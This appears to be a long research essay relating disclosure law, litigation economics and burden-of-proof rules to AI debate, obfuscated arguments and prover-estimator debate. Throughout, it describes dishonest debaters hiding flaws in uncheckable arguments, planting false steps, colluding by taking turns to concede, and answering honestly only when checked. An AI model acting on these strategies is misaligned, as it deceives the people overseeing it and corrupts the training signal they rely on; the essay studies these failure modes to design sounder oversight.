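**Strict liability** makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes, whatever it knew and however careful it was. Suppose a heater costs $100 to make and will cause an average of either $10 or $50 in harm, and the firm doesn't know which. Its full cost is $110 or $150 whether or not it finds out, so learning the figure helps it set the right price. Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose makes no difference under this rule, because buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. If buyers could reduce the harm by taking precautions, the firm would want to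 tell them about even serious risks.

Under a **negligence** rule, by contrast, the firm pays only if it took too little care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take enough care to avoid liability, so they have the same incentives to disclose as they would without liability. A negligence rule for debaters would fail for a similar reason. The dishonest debater could check its argument as thoroughly as anyone reasonably could and still not find the false step.

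A **warranty** is a promise to pay if something turns out to be wrong. Suppose homeowners can promise buyers $50,000 if water ever appears under the house. The promise costs an owner who sees a 10% chance of water $5,000 on average, and an owner who sees a 60% chance $30,000. Confident owners will offer it more readily, so buyers can infer something about an owner's suspicions from the offer, even though nobody has surveyed the house. Bar-Gill and Porat doubt that warranties can solve the whole problem, because even a well-informed seller may be badly placed to bear the risk, especially if the warranty covers every possible defect in the house.

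| Rule | What someone must show | Effect on a seller who hasn't tested | Effect on a debater with an obfuscated argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to disclose known defects | The seller knew of the defect | None, though it may discourage testing | None if the duty covers only steps |
| Fraud | The speaker made a false statement without believing it | None if the seller made no claim | It could apply, but proof is unlikely |
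| Negligence | The seller took too little care | None if the seller took due care | Little, since careful checking won't find the flaw |
| Warranty or strict liability | The promise failed or the product caused harm | The seller pays | A penalty if the conclusion proves false |

A penalty for being wrong is the rule best suited to a dishonest debater. It relies on the debater knowing that its conclusion is false, but nobody has to identify the false step or prove what the debater believed. An honest debater that is 95% sure of its answer would face one twentieth the expected penalty of a dishonest debater that is certain its answer is wrong.

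### Designing the search

A homeowner can decline to hire a surveyor, but she can't make her house impossible to survey. A debater can come close to making its argument impossible to check, because it chooses which argument to offer and can deliberately pick one whose false step nobody, including itself, can find.

In DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, sellers also have some control over the search. Each seller starts out uninformed and privately picks a test. Any test may produce no result, and a seller who gets a bad result can pretend to have got none. For instance, a PhD student looking for an academic job might send a paper to a journal. She tells employers if the journal invites her to revise it but says nothing if it rejects the paper, and they can't tell whether she ever submitted it.

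In the model, sellers prefer accurate tests that usually produce a result, rather than uninformative ones. Buyers can't see which test a silent seller took, so a seller who secretly switches to a better test still gets the usual price for silence when the result is bad, and he has a good result to show more often. The main distortion is that sellers favour simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass.

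The dishonest debater has the opposite incentive. It may win if its opponent finds nothing, whereas a seller with no result to show gets a lower price. A judge could reverse this incentive by marking down any argument that the opponent had no realistic chance of checking. A debater with a choice of arguments would then prefer one that is easy to check. However, this rule would also penalise correct answers supported only by long, fragile arguments.

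DeMarzo and colleagues also consider sellers who have some private information about their product's quality before they choose a test. Sellers who expect to do well can distinguish themselves by choosing a harder test. An honest debater could do the same by offering an argument that would be easy to attack if it were wrong, provided it can find one.

### Defects that never come to light

Warranties and strict liability both depend on somebody eventually noticing the defect, such as when water appears in the cellar or a heater injures its owner. Suits against companies for hiding information also need a trigger. In *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024), the trigger is a fall in the share price of a firm that had disclosed nothing. A wrong answer to a difficult question may never produce such an event.

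If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a debater gains 2 points by winning with a false conclusion instead of losing. If the truth comes out with probability r, a later penalty deters the debater only if it is larger than 2/r. The penalty must exceed 20 if one wrong answer in ten comes to light, and 2,000 if only one in 1,000 does. Penalties of that size would be a poor way to train an AI system. At the one-in-1,000 rate, a system that won 500 debates with false conclusions during training would have a 61% chance of never being penalised, and so might never learn to avoid them.

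Penalties for being wrong are more practical when the correct answer becomes known fairly soon, as with a forecast of next month's sales. For other questions, researchers could pay for a full investigation of a random sample. The sample would have to include the kinds of question on which obfuscated arguments work, and the system must be unable to tell which answers researchers will check. If no investigation can settle those kinds of question, a system could learn to answer honestly when people can check and keep winning dishonestly when they can't.

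## Opposed parties before a judge: what a zero-sum verdict changes

A buyer who distrusts a seller can decline to buy, but a judge in a lawsuit has to rule for one side and against the other. Courts therefore resemble debate more closely than shops do, and economists have studied since the 1980s when self-interested parties will tell a court what it needs to know. AI debate researchers have studied these incentives less. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original debate proposal mentions the zero-sum scoring only briefly and doesn't analyse the game it creates.

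### How opposed parties can inform a naive judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that people competing to persuade a decision-maker will bring out all the relevant facts only under certain conditions.

Suppose a burst pipe did $8,000 of damage to a house, and the homeowner and the plumber she is suing both have a surveyor's report that proves it. The arbitrator is naive, meaning that he believes whatever he can verify and never wonders what a party has left out. The homeowner will show him the report if he is about to award $5,000, and the plumber will show it if he is about to award $12,000. Whichever way he errs, one of them gains by correcting him, so he reaches the right figure without interpreting anyone's silence.

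If the homeowner were the only party who could speak, she would withhold the report whenever the arbitrator was about to award too much. A sceptical arbitrator could still make her produce it by awarding nothing until she did, but only if he knew that such reports exist and that she wants a larger award. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and well informed.

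When the decision-maker is unsophisticated, competition alone is generally not enough to bring out the truth. Two heater makers may compete fiercely, but if both know that heaters of this kind can leak carbon monoxide, neither wants to mention it. The hotel chain Transparent also had no reason to expose its competitor's charges, because of the curse of debiasing. The parties' interests have to be opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition from Milgrom and Roberts as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. A zero-sum verdict meets this condition because the side that is right always wants the judge to know it.

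The argument also requires that this party knows the truth, can prove it, and has a judge who will understand the proof. Milgrom and Roberts assume that parties hold verifiable information, so whoever knows something can prove it. In a debate about an obfuscated argument, the honest debater who is about to lose knows that the conclusion is wrong but has nothing equivalent to the surveyor's report to prove it.

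Even debaters who know every fact may be unable to prove their case. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a simple game in which two fully informed debaters take turns revealing one fact each to a judge who can take in only a limited number. They prove that the truth wins if each debater alone has enough turns to reveal every fact that matters.

For example, the question might be whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. With ten turns each, the debaters could together reveal all 20. But if the dishonest debater spends one turn on something irrelevant, the judge sees at most 19 switches and still thinks odd and even are equally likely. Under the scoring, each debater loses points for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for its opponent's distance. Both answers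 are now equally far from the judge's belief, so the dishonest debater gets a draw instead of a certain loss.

An honest debater in the switches game could prove its case with ten more turns, but these would hardly help one facing an obfuscated argument with a million steps, because that debater doesn't know which steps to show.

### Who should lose when nobody has proof

Real litigants often lack evidence, and a judge can't be sure whether a silent one has any. In Shin (1994), *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, an arbitrator decides how much compensation a defendant owes. Both sides can submit proof but can't show how much they know, so a silent party may just not know anything relevant, as in Dye's model. Unravelling fails, but the arbitrator can still use a fairly simple rule that adjusts for how well informed each side is likely to be.

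A simplified example shows why the adjustment matters. A patient sues a hospital for negligence, and half of such patients are in the right. Hospitals keep detailed records, so a hospital that gave proper care can prove it with probability a = 0.9. A patient who received poor care can prove it with probability b = 0.3. If neither side offers proof, the chance that the hospital is in the right is

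(1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)] = 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5%

The judge should therefore find for the patient. This puts the burden of proof on the hospital, meaning that the hospital loses when the matter is not settled. The judge then gets 5% of all cases wrong, compared with 35% if the patient bore the burden. Garnett notes in *Demystifying the Burden of Proof in International Arbitration* that the burden may decide the outcome when evidence is limited.

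*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their own cases, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof to learn something from an inconclusive contest.

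In the hospital example, an equally well-informed investigator would find proof 60% of the time, whichever side was right. If he found none, that would favour neither side, so he would have to guess.

| Chance that a hospital in the right has proof | Chance that a patient in the right has proof | Wrong rulings, adversarial | Wrong rulings, inquisitorial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
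| 75% | 45% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

The procedures tie in the first row of this simplified version, although the adversarial one always does better in Shin's own model. Shin's 1996 draft of the same paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns from improving one party's information. In the example, if the patient's chance of having proof stays at 60%, raising the hospital's chance from 30% to 60% doesn't reduce the share of wrong rulings, but raising it from 60% to 90% cuts that share from 20% to 5%.

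Opposed parties may also search harder for evidence. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that two advocates, each rewarded for winning, can have better incentives to gather it than one investigator who must search for both sides, because his findings for one side may cancel his findings for the other. Debate already gives both AI systems that incentive, but the incentive doesn't help when the search is infeasible.

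The judge in Shin's model can learn from seeing no proof only if one side would probably have had some. When an argument is too long to check, neither its defender nor its critic is likely to have proof, so the judge learns almost nothing when none is presented.

A party with no evidence can sometimes show that it isn't hiding anything. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) models a dispute in which both parties, one party or neither may hold a piece of evidence that nobody can forge. When lawyers are expensive, parties without evidence hire one to avoid the suspicion that silence would otherwise create. Parties with very bad evidence also hire lawyers, but those with moderately bad evidence disclose it rather than pay the fee. This makes rulings more accurate, and accuracy increases as the fee rises.

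Penalizing a debater for raising an unproved doubt wouldn't work in the same way. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument has no evidence to disclose, and neither does a dishonest critic of a sound one. Both gain the same amount if the judge believes them, so each will accept any penalty the other would.

### Walking away from a sale and rejecting an argument

A buyer who has doubts about a printer can leave the shop, and only the seller loses, say, the $40 it would have made on the sale.

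| Decision | Seller or debater making the case | Other side | Buyer or judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer takes the printer | $40 | $0 | Gains or loses, depending on the price of ink |
| Buyer walks away | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Judge accepts the argument | +1 | −1 | Gets the right answer if the conclusion is true |
| Judge rejects the argument | −1 | +1 | Gets the right answer if the conclusion is false |

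A competing shop could frighten the buyer with rumours about the printer, but it would profit only if she then bought from it. In a debate, the opponent gains 2 points whenever it persuades a judge to reject an argument the judge was about to accept. It can try this even on a sound argument, by insisting there must be a mistake somewhere.

Scepticism has different effects in consumer markets and in AI debate. A buyer who becomes warier of hidden charges protects herself and at worst passes up a good product. A judge who becomes warier of long arguments will reject more obfuscated ones, but will also side more often with dishonest critics of sound arguments.

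Casting doubt can mislead courts too. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) model two opposed parties who gather information and choose what to disclose. Decisions get worse when each party can cross-examine the other to persuade the decision-maker that the opponent is withholding something. Both parties become less likely to gather information, and the questioning too often makes the truth look false. If a party's own advocate can then question it again, more information reaches the decision-maker, but decisions may or may not be better than without cross-examination.

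*Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* recommends that any court that permits cross-examination also permit this second round of questions. Debate protocols already let a debater reply to an objection. A reply works well against a specific doubt, because the defender of a sound argument can show that the disputed step is correct. But if the objection is that one of a million steps is wrong, the defender can show only that a few of them are correct.

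### Two rules and the mistakes they cause

Let h be the share of sound arguments among those that are too complex for anyone to check in full and in which nobody has found a flaw. Assume for simplicity that sound arguments have true conclusions and flawed ones have false conclusions. A judge who accepts every argument unless someone refutes it will wrongly accept the flawed ones, a share of 1 − h, while a judge who rejects every argument unless someone proves it will wrongly reject the sound ones, a share of h.

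If 700 of 1,000 such arguments are sound, accepting them all causes 300 mistakes and rejecting them all causes 700. If only 200 are sound, accepting causes 800 mistakes and rejecting causes 200. The judge should choose the rule that causes fewer mistakes, but this requires knowing roughly what h is.

The judge might hope to do better by looking at an argument's length, its style, its subject or the results of a few spot checks. This can't help if sound and flawed arguments look alike in all these respects, as the physics arguments largely did. Whatever rule the judge uses will then accept the same proportion of both kinds. Call that proportion Q. The judge wrongly rejects h(1 − Q) of the arguments and wrongly accepts (1 − h)Q, so the total share of mistakes is

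(1 − Q) × h + Q × (1 − h)

This error rate is a weighted average of h and 1 − h, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. When 70% of arguments are sound, a judge who accepts half of all arguments at random is wrong 50% of the time, compared with 30% for a judge who accepts them all.

Small differences in appearance between sound and flawed arguments help a judge a little. Suppose half the arguments are sound, and 60% of the sound ones but only 50% of the flawed ones are tidily organised. A judge who accepts the tidy arguments and rejects the rest is wrong 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement is unlikely to last, though, because dishonest debaters can learn to write tidy arguments.

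The effect on training is at least as serious as the mistakes themselves. A debater whose argument the judge accepts with probability Q has an expected score of Q − (1 − Q), or 2Q − 1. This score is the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so on these questions the debate doesn't reward being right. The share of sound arguments may then fall as training continues. If 90% of unrefuted arguments were sound at first, a judge who accepted all of them could end up wrong half the time while still following the same rule.

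Knowing h doesn't help the judge when both debaters offer complex arguments for opposite conclusions. One argument is sound and the other is flawed. If the judge can't tell them apart and the debaters speak in random order, the judge will pick the flawed one half the time under any rule.

### When irrelevant details reveal the better case

A judge can sometimes find the right answer by using details that have nothing to do with the question. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. She believes there have been 40 increases, 32 supporting one view and eight supporting the other, but she doesn't know which view has the 32. Two economists argue for opposite sides, and she has time to check only four examples from each.

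Both economists can easily supply four examples, so she learns nothing from the examples alone. But she can announce beforehand that she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit.

An economist with 32 examples can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while an economist with eight can do so in only 70. Suppose the politician announces a random ranking of every possible submission by each economist and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with more evidence will win with probability 35,960/36,030, or about 99.8%. If the economists know each other's examples, a more complicated rule brings the chance of a mistake below 0.004%.

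Finding the best rule can be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But they also show that a judge doesn't always have to understand a subject to choose between two experts.

It depends on the right side having many more valid submissions and on the politician checking the ones she receives. An economist who submits a false example loses at once. A judge can't disqualify an obfuscated argument this way, and the dishonest side may have more arguments to choose from. In the debate about RSA-2048, every suitable value of X gives the dishonest debater another argument with a hidden flaw. The honest debater has far fewer known primality tests to use, so a random ranking would probably favour the dishonest debater.

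Protocols that ask people to judge individual steps have limits too. A protocol treats human judgement as a black box if it can use a person's verdict on a claim but not how the person reached it. Li and colleagues prove that any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed subclaim, where d is the number of layers in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive each claim is to those below it. For their literature review, that is on the order of 125,000 queries. They conclude that further progress will require dropping the black-box assumption.

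### Letting the judge decline to decide

A judge who could refuse to name a winner would have something like the buyer's option to walk away. Kovařík and Carey mention a possible extension of their model that would let the judge ignore suspicious or uninformative debates.

Whether the judge should refuse to decide depends on how bad it is to have no answer. Suppose the debate concerns a yes-or-no question, and the judge loses 10 points for a wrong answer and 2 for no answer. If h is the share of such arguments that are sound, the judge loses 10(1 − h) points on average by accepting an unchecked argument, and 10h by rejecting it and adopting the opposite answer. Refusing loses the fewest points when h is between 20% and 80%. If h is 90%, the judge should accept, with an average loss of 1 point.

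The debaters also need a score for a refused debate. The next table shows what happens to a critic who says the argument has a flaw but can't point to it, when the judge would otherwise have accepted the argument.

| Judge's response to the doubt | Critic's score | Critic's gain from raising it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the argument anyway | −1 | 0 |
| Refuses to decide, and both sides score −1 | −1 | 0 |
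| Refuses to decide, and both sides score 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects the argument | +1 | 2 |

If the judge can't tell an honest critic from a dishonest one, no score for a refusal to rule can discourage the dishonest critic without also discouraging the honest one. Scoring both sides 0 keeps the game zero-sum and halves the gain from casting doubt on a sound argument, but it also halves the reward for an honest warning about an obfuscated one. Scoring both sides −1 removes the dishonest critic's gain entirely, but it also removes the honest critic's reason to warn the judge.

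A score of −1 for both sides also gives the debaters a reason to cooperate with each other. Their combined score is −2 when the judge refuses to decide and zero after an ordinary verdict. Two systems that expected to meet repeatedly would therefore do better by taking turns to concede than by arguing until the judge gave up, and the judge would lose the benefit of an opposing debater.

The main advantage of a neutral refusal is that it encourages debaters to choose checkable arguments, as marking down arguments that nobody can check also does. Suppose a system can defend either a correct answer with a checkable argument or a wrong answer with an obfuscated one. If the judge accepts every unrefuted argument, the system earns +1 either way. If the judge refuses to decide when an argument is too complex to check, the system still earns +1 for the correct answer but 0 for the wrong one, so it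 has a reason to be honest.

If the only argument for the correct answer is long and fragile, an honest debater and a dishonest one both score 0, so training does not favor the correct answer.

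## Prover-estimator debate: pricing doubt instead of finding the flaw

A critic facing an obfuscated argument is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't name a false step. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the critic win by estimating how likely each step is to be true instead of naming a false one.

Code reviewers are often in a similar position. A reviewer reading a 1,000-line function may be sure it has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. The reviewer can still say the code probably doesn't work and ask for tests.

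In this protocol, the prover states an answer and breaks the argument for it into steps, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the steps. The prover also chooses which step to examine next, a choice the critic made in earlier protocols. This account follows the July 2026 revision of the paper, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues made with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun to correct an error in one of its definitions.

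### One round of the protocol

The prover first answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four stages:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into steps, under a rule that both sides know, such as "the claim is true if every step is true".
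3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false steps. (Ten steps have 1,024 combinations.) Statisticians call this full list a joint distribution. It also fixes the probability of each single step and of the claim itself.
4. The prover picks one of the steps, which becomes the claim for the next round.

After the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true.

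Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.2, and the prover said this was too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the steps imply 0.7 for the claim, the prover gains 0.5 and the estimator loses 0.5. If they imply 0.1, the prover loses 0.1. The prover scores nothing for saying "about right". When a person judges the last claim, their verdict counts as a probability of 1 or 0. So the estimator loses points whenever the prover can predict which way its estimates will move.

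Later rounds have more weight. The human verdict has a weight of 1, the round before it 1/ρ, the round before that 1/ρ², and so on, where ρ is a number the designers choose. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer. With d rounds, this reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).

### Ten steps, one of them false

Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One step is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each step then has a 0.9 probability of being true, and the conclusion has a probability of 0, because the ten steps are never all true together.

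The estimator needs the joint distribution to say this. If it could only give each step a probability of 0.9 and treat the steps as independent, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. The prover could then exploit the gap between 35% and the estimator's initial estimate of 0.

The prover now has to pick a step. Suppose a person checks that step straight away.

| What the prover says about the 0.9 | Score if the step is true (90% of the time) | Score if the step is false (10% of the time) | Average score |
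| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prover says that the estimate is too low, it exposes an error of 0.1 nine times in ten and loses all its gains the tenth time. No choice gives it a positive average gain unless it knows better than the estimator where the false step is.

The prover can instead split the chosen step into ten more. The estimator then spreads its remaining 10% of doubt over the new steps, giving each a probability of 0.99. Together they still imply 0.9 for the step above, so the estimator has not contradicted itself. If the new step that the prover picks is true, the prover can expose an error of only 0.01, or 0.001 after another split.

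In the basic form of debate, an honest critic of the same argument has a one in ten chance of guessing the branch with the flaw, and a one in 100 chance after two splits. Prover-estimator debate puts the burden of proof on the prover, who has to do the searching and gets no reward if neither side can find the flaw.

### How delicate an argument may be

Small doubts about the steps weaken some arguments more than others. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the relevant papers support it, when two-thirds of them do. If 40 of 60 papers support the claim, an estimator that denies it has to count at least ten of the 40 as wrong. Even if the estimator spreads this doubt evenly, it must give each of the 40 a probability of 0.75 when the truth is 1, which is an error of 0.25 per step. It can deny the conclusion of a sound ten-step argument with an error of only 0.1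 per step.

Stability measures this difference. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its steps change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε. The majority argument has ρ = 1/0.25 = 4, and the ten-step argument has ρ = 1/0.1 = 10. In general, an argument that needs all of its q steps has ρ = q.

The protocol's designers set its weights to match the least stable arguments they want to allow. Suppose they choose ρ = 4 and three rounds. If the estimator agrees with a correct answer, the prover receives the opening reward of 1/256. If the estimator denies the answer completely, stability forces it to be wrong by at least 1/4 on some step. An honest prover picks that step. The estimator must then either correct itself and lose points, or be wrong by at least 1/16 on some step in the next round and 1/64 in the one after. A person then exposes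 the error of 1/64, which gives the prover more than the 1/256 it missed at the start, so the estimator does best to agree.

| Argument | Smallest error per step that overturns the conclusion | Parameter | Reward an honest prover can count on with three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 60 papers support the claim | 0.25 | 4 | 1/256 |
| The same, plus one further claim that must be true | 0.2 | 5 | 1/625 |
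| Ten steps, all necessary | 0.1 | 10 | 1/10,000 |

A reward of 1/10,000 is hard to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, which is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. For the ten-step argument, this is no better than having a critic guess which step to challenge.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using the estimator's error on each step given the results of the steps before it, while the revision uses each step's overall probability. The difference matters when the estimator's probabilities imply that mistakes come in clusters. Suppose it assigns a 4% chance to ten of the 40 supporting papers being wrong, with any ten equally likely, and a 96% chance to none being wrong. Each paper's overall probability is then off by only 1%, but the conclusion is off by 4%. The 2025 definition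 would count large errors here, because after nine papers have turned out wrong, the estimator gives the others a much lower probability of being right.

It also lets errors grow on the way up to the conclusion, whereas the main theorem of 2025 required them to shrink by half. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, gives the example of an estimator that is 90% sure of each step and should then be about 95% sure of the conclusion. Barnes pointed out in a comment that this requirement excluded any argument in which errors can build up, including any proof that needs every step. Such arguments are now allowed, but the reward for them is very small.

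### Making an argument more stable

A prover can make an argument more stable by offering several pieces of evidence for each claim and relying on the majority. John von Neumann used the same method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If three pieces of evidence each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A pool of mortgages is safe on the same condition. A bank that assumes its borrowers default independently will be badly wrong if they all work at the same factory. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of seemingly independent evidence that come from one source. The protocol doesn't check for this. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, stability normally affects only whether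 an honest prover can win, but if the prover gets its stability from a majority vote, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

UK AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one point where a single mistake makes the whole argument fail. For example, a prover may begin by restating a vague question more precisely. If the restatement is wrong, all the evidence that follows is irrelevant. The revised definition allows one such point. Adding it to the majority argument raises the parameter from 4 to 5, as the middle row of the table shows.

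Mathematical proofs are harder to rescue, since they usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters give mathematical claims to Lean, a program that checks proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is **completeness**. If, on nearly all questions, an honest prover can answer every step correctly and its argument is stable with parameter ρ, then it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on those questions, however much computing power the estimator has.

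**Soundness** concerns provers that may be dishonest. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error that the designers choose. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and contain steps that neither side can settle. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a prover that is always right can earn at least 0.0039, while one that is right 60% of the time can earn at most 0.0023 plus η.

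Soundness holds on average. On a particular question, a prover may still get a higher reward for a wrong answer. But over many questions it gets more reward by being right, and researchers can use its average reward to check whether training has worked, provided the estimator is good enough.

The proof builds this estimator gradually, starting with the same probability for every combination of steps. Whenever the prover has a test that can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to remove the prover's advantage, then looks for another test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that no such test remains after a limited number of adjustments. The final estimates may still be far from the truth, like the 0.9 given to the false step in the ten-step example, but the prover can't exploit the difference.

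The cost of running the estimator is on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

operations, where q is the number of steps in each split and n is the length of the question. Each operation may include asking the prover something. The cost rises very quickly with q because the estimator has to consider every combination of steps. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two steps, about 164,000 for five and about 11 billion for ten. An estimator could not handle 60 papers at once, so the prover would have to present them in small groups, which might change the argument's stability.

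The margin η also adds a lot of computation, because it has to be well below the reward at stake. If η is a tenth of the guaranteed reward and there are three rounds, 1/η² is about 6.6 million for ρ = 4 and 10 billion for ρ = 10.

These are upper limits, and a real estimator might need much less. A bigger problem is that the theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Each adjustment in the proof requires knowing the true answers, which could take exponential time to work out. UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable without further assumptions.

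In practice, researchers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that the agents they trained fell into degenerate strategies instead.

The order of training also matters. The estimator in the proof is a response to one particular prover. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

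### Pricing a pool of used cars

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't compare their protocol with a market, so the following comparison is original analysis.

Suppose someone offers a dealer ten used cars. Nine are worth $10,000 each and one is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. The dealer can price each car at $9,000, and the whole group at $90,000, without finding the worthless one. The estimator does the same when it gives each of an argument's ten steps a probability of 0.9. But a single false step makes the conclusion worthless, while a single bad car lowers the value of the group by only a tenth. In this respect, the argument is more like financial products that pay nothing once defaults pass a certain number.

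Sound but delicate arguments do badly in this protocol, much as good cars do in Akerlof's market for lemons. Suppose the designers set ρ = 4, and an honest prover has a correct answer whose only supporting argument splits every claim into ten necessary steps. The estimator can treat this argument just as it would an obfuscated one, assigning probability 0 to the conclusion and 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 to the steps at successive levels.

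| Rounds | Prover's reward if the estimator agrees | Prover's reward if the estimator doubts the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.000061 | 0.000001 |

The estimator will doubt the argument because it loses less by doing so. With six rounds, the honest prover receives less than a sixtieth of the reward that a stable argument would have received. If η is a tenth of the guaranteed reward, this is also less than η, so the theorem no longer ensures that a correct answer is rewarded more than a wrong one. The correct answer then drops out of training, much as good cars drop out of the market.

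But the cause is different. In Akerlof's market, if an owner could prove that her car was good, the buyer would pay more, and both would gain. An estimator with proof that the argument was sound would still gain by reporting doubt, because it loses whatever the prover earns. Better information would therefore bring good cars back to the market, but it would not make the estimator report less doubt about delicate arguments. The designers can change this incentive by choosing a larger ρ, but that makes everyone's reward smaller.

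The comparison also fails if the owner of the ten cars knows which one is the lemon, because he could then sell that one for $9,000 and keep the rest. The dealer can safely offer a single price for every car only if the owner can't tell them apart either. Similarly, the estimator can safely assign each step a probability of 0.9 because nobody knows which step of an obfuscated argument is false.

A prover that had planted the false step could pick that step, say that the estimate of 0.9 was too high, and gain 0.9 when a person checked it. It would then earn points by exposing the flaw in its own argument for a wrong answer.

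When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes the two sides have similar knowledge and computing power, for example because they are copies of the same model. He thought a prover shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar estimator that could see the prover's reasoning or the information the prover was using. He said the guarantee would not hold against a stronger or very different prover.

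Market remedies for hidden flaws and prover-estimator debate have roughly opposite strengths. Questioning a bank's staff or seizing its records works only when there is a trapdoor to find, whereas prover-estimator debate works when there is none. If there is a trapdoor, the debate works only if the estimator has access to it.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the proofs but didn't think they should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading".

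For Barnes, the problem had always been how to tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one that is just as long and fragile. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that means ignoring sound ones too. Barnes said that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. In the debate about RSA-2048, for instance, the honest side's proof is itself a chain in which every step must hold.

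Irving agreed and added that UK AISI hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, was less ready to agree. He suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that these arguments threaten only the honest side's ability to win, and that the result should matter a good deal to them.

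Barnes is right about fragile arguments, even after the 2026 revision, which accepts them only for a tiny reward. Still, the protocol is better than ignoring every long argument. An honest prover with a long but stable argument can win, and a dishonest one can't force a draw by making its argument too complex to check. The protocol's value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows.

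Barnes thought the physics debates might be more hopeful than they had seemed, because the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. As a less hopeful case, she mentioned translating a language that has no existing translations to learn from. An AI system might become good at this without having any compact, stable argument that a particular translation is right.

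She would also like a protocol that recognises when the debaters would be able to locate a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible, even when the full proof is long and needs every step. A judge could trust a long, fragile argument of that kind, but not one about the factors of a huge number, where the debaters might be unable to find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

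Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook proof, and the judge would decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

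### Checking one step at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. The first debater splits a claim into steps and says which are true. The second debater then calculates how sensitive the claim is to those steps. If this sensitivity is above the agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a step at random, and they repeat the process with that step. A person checks the final step.

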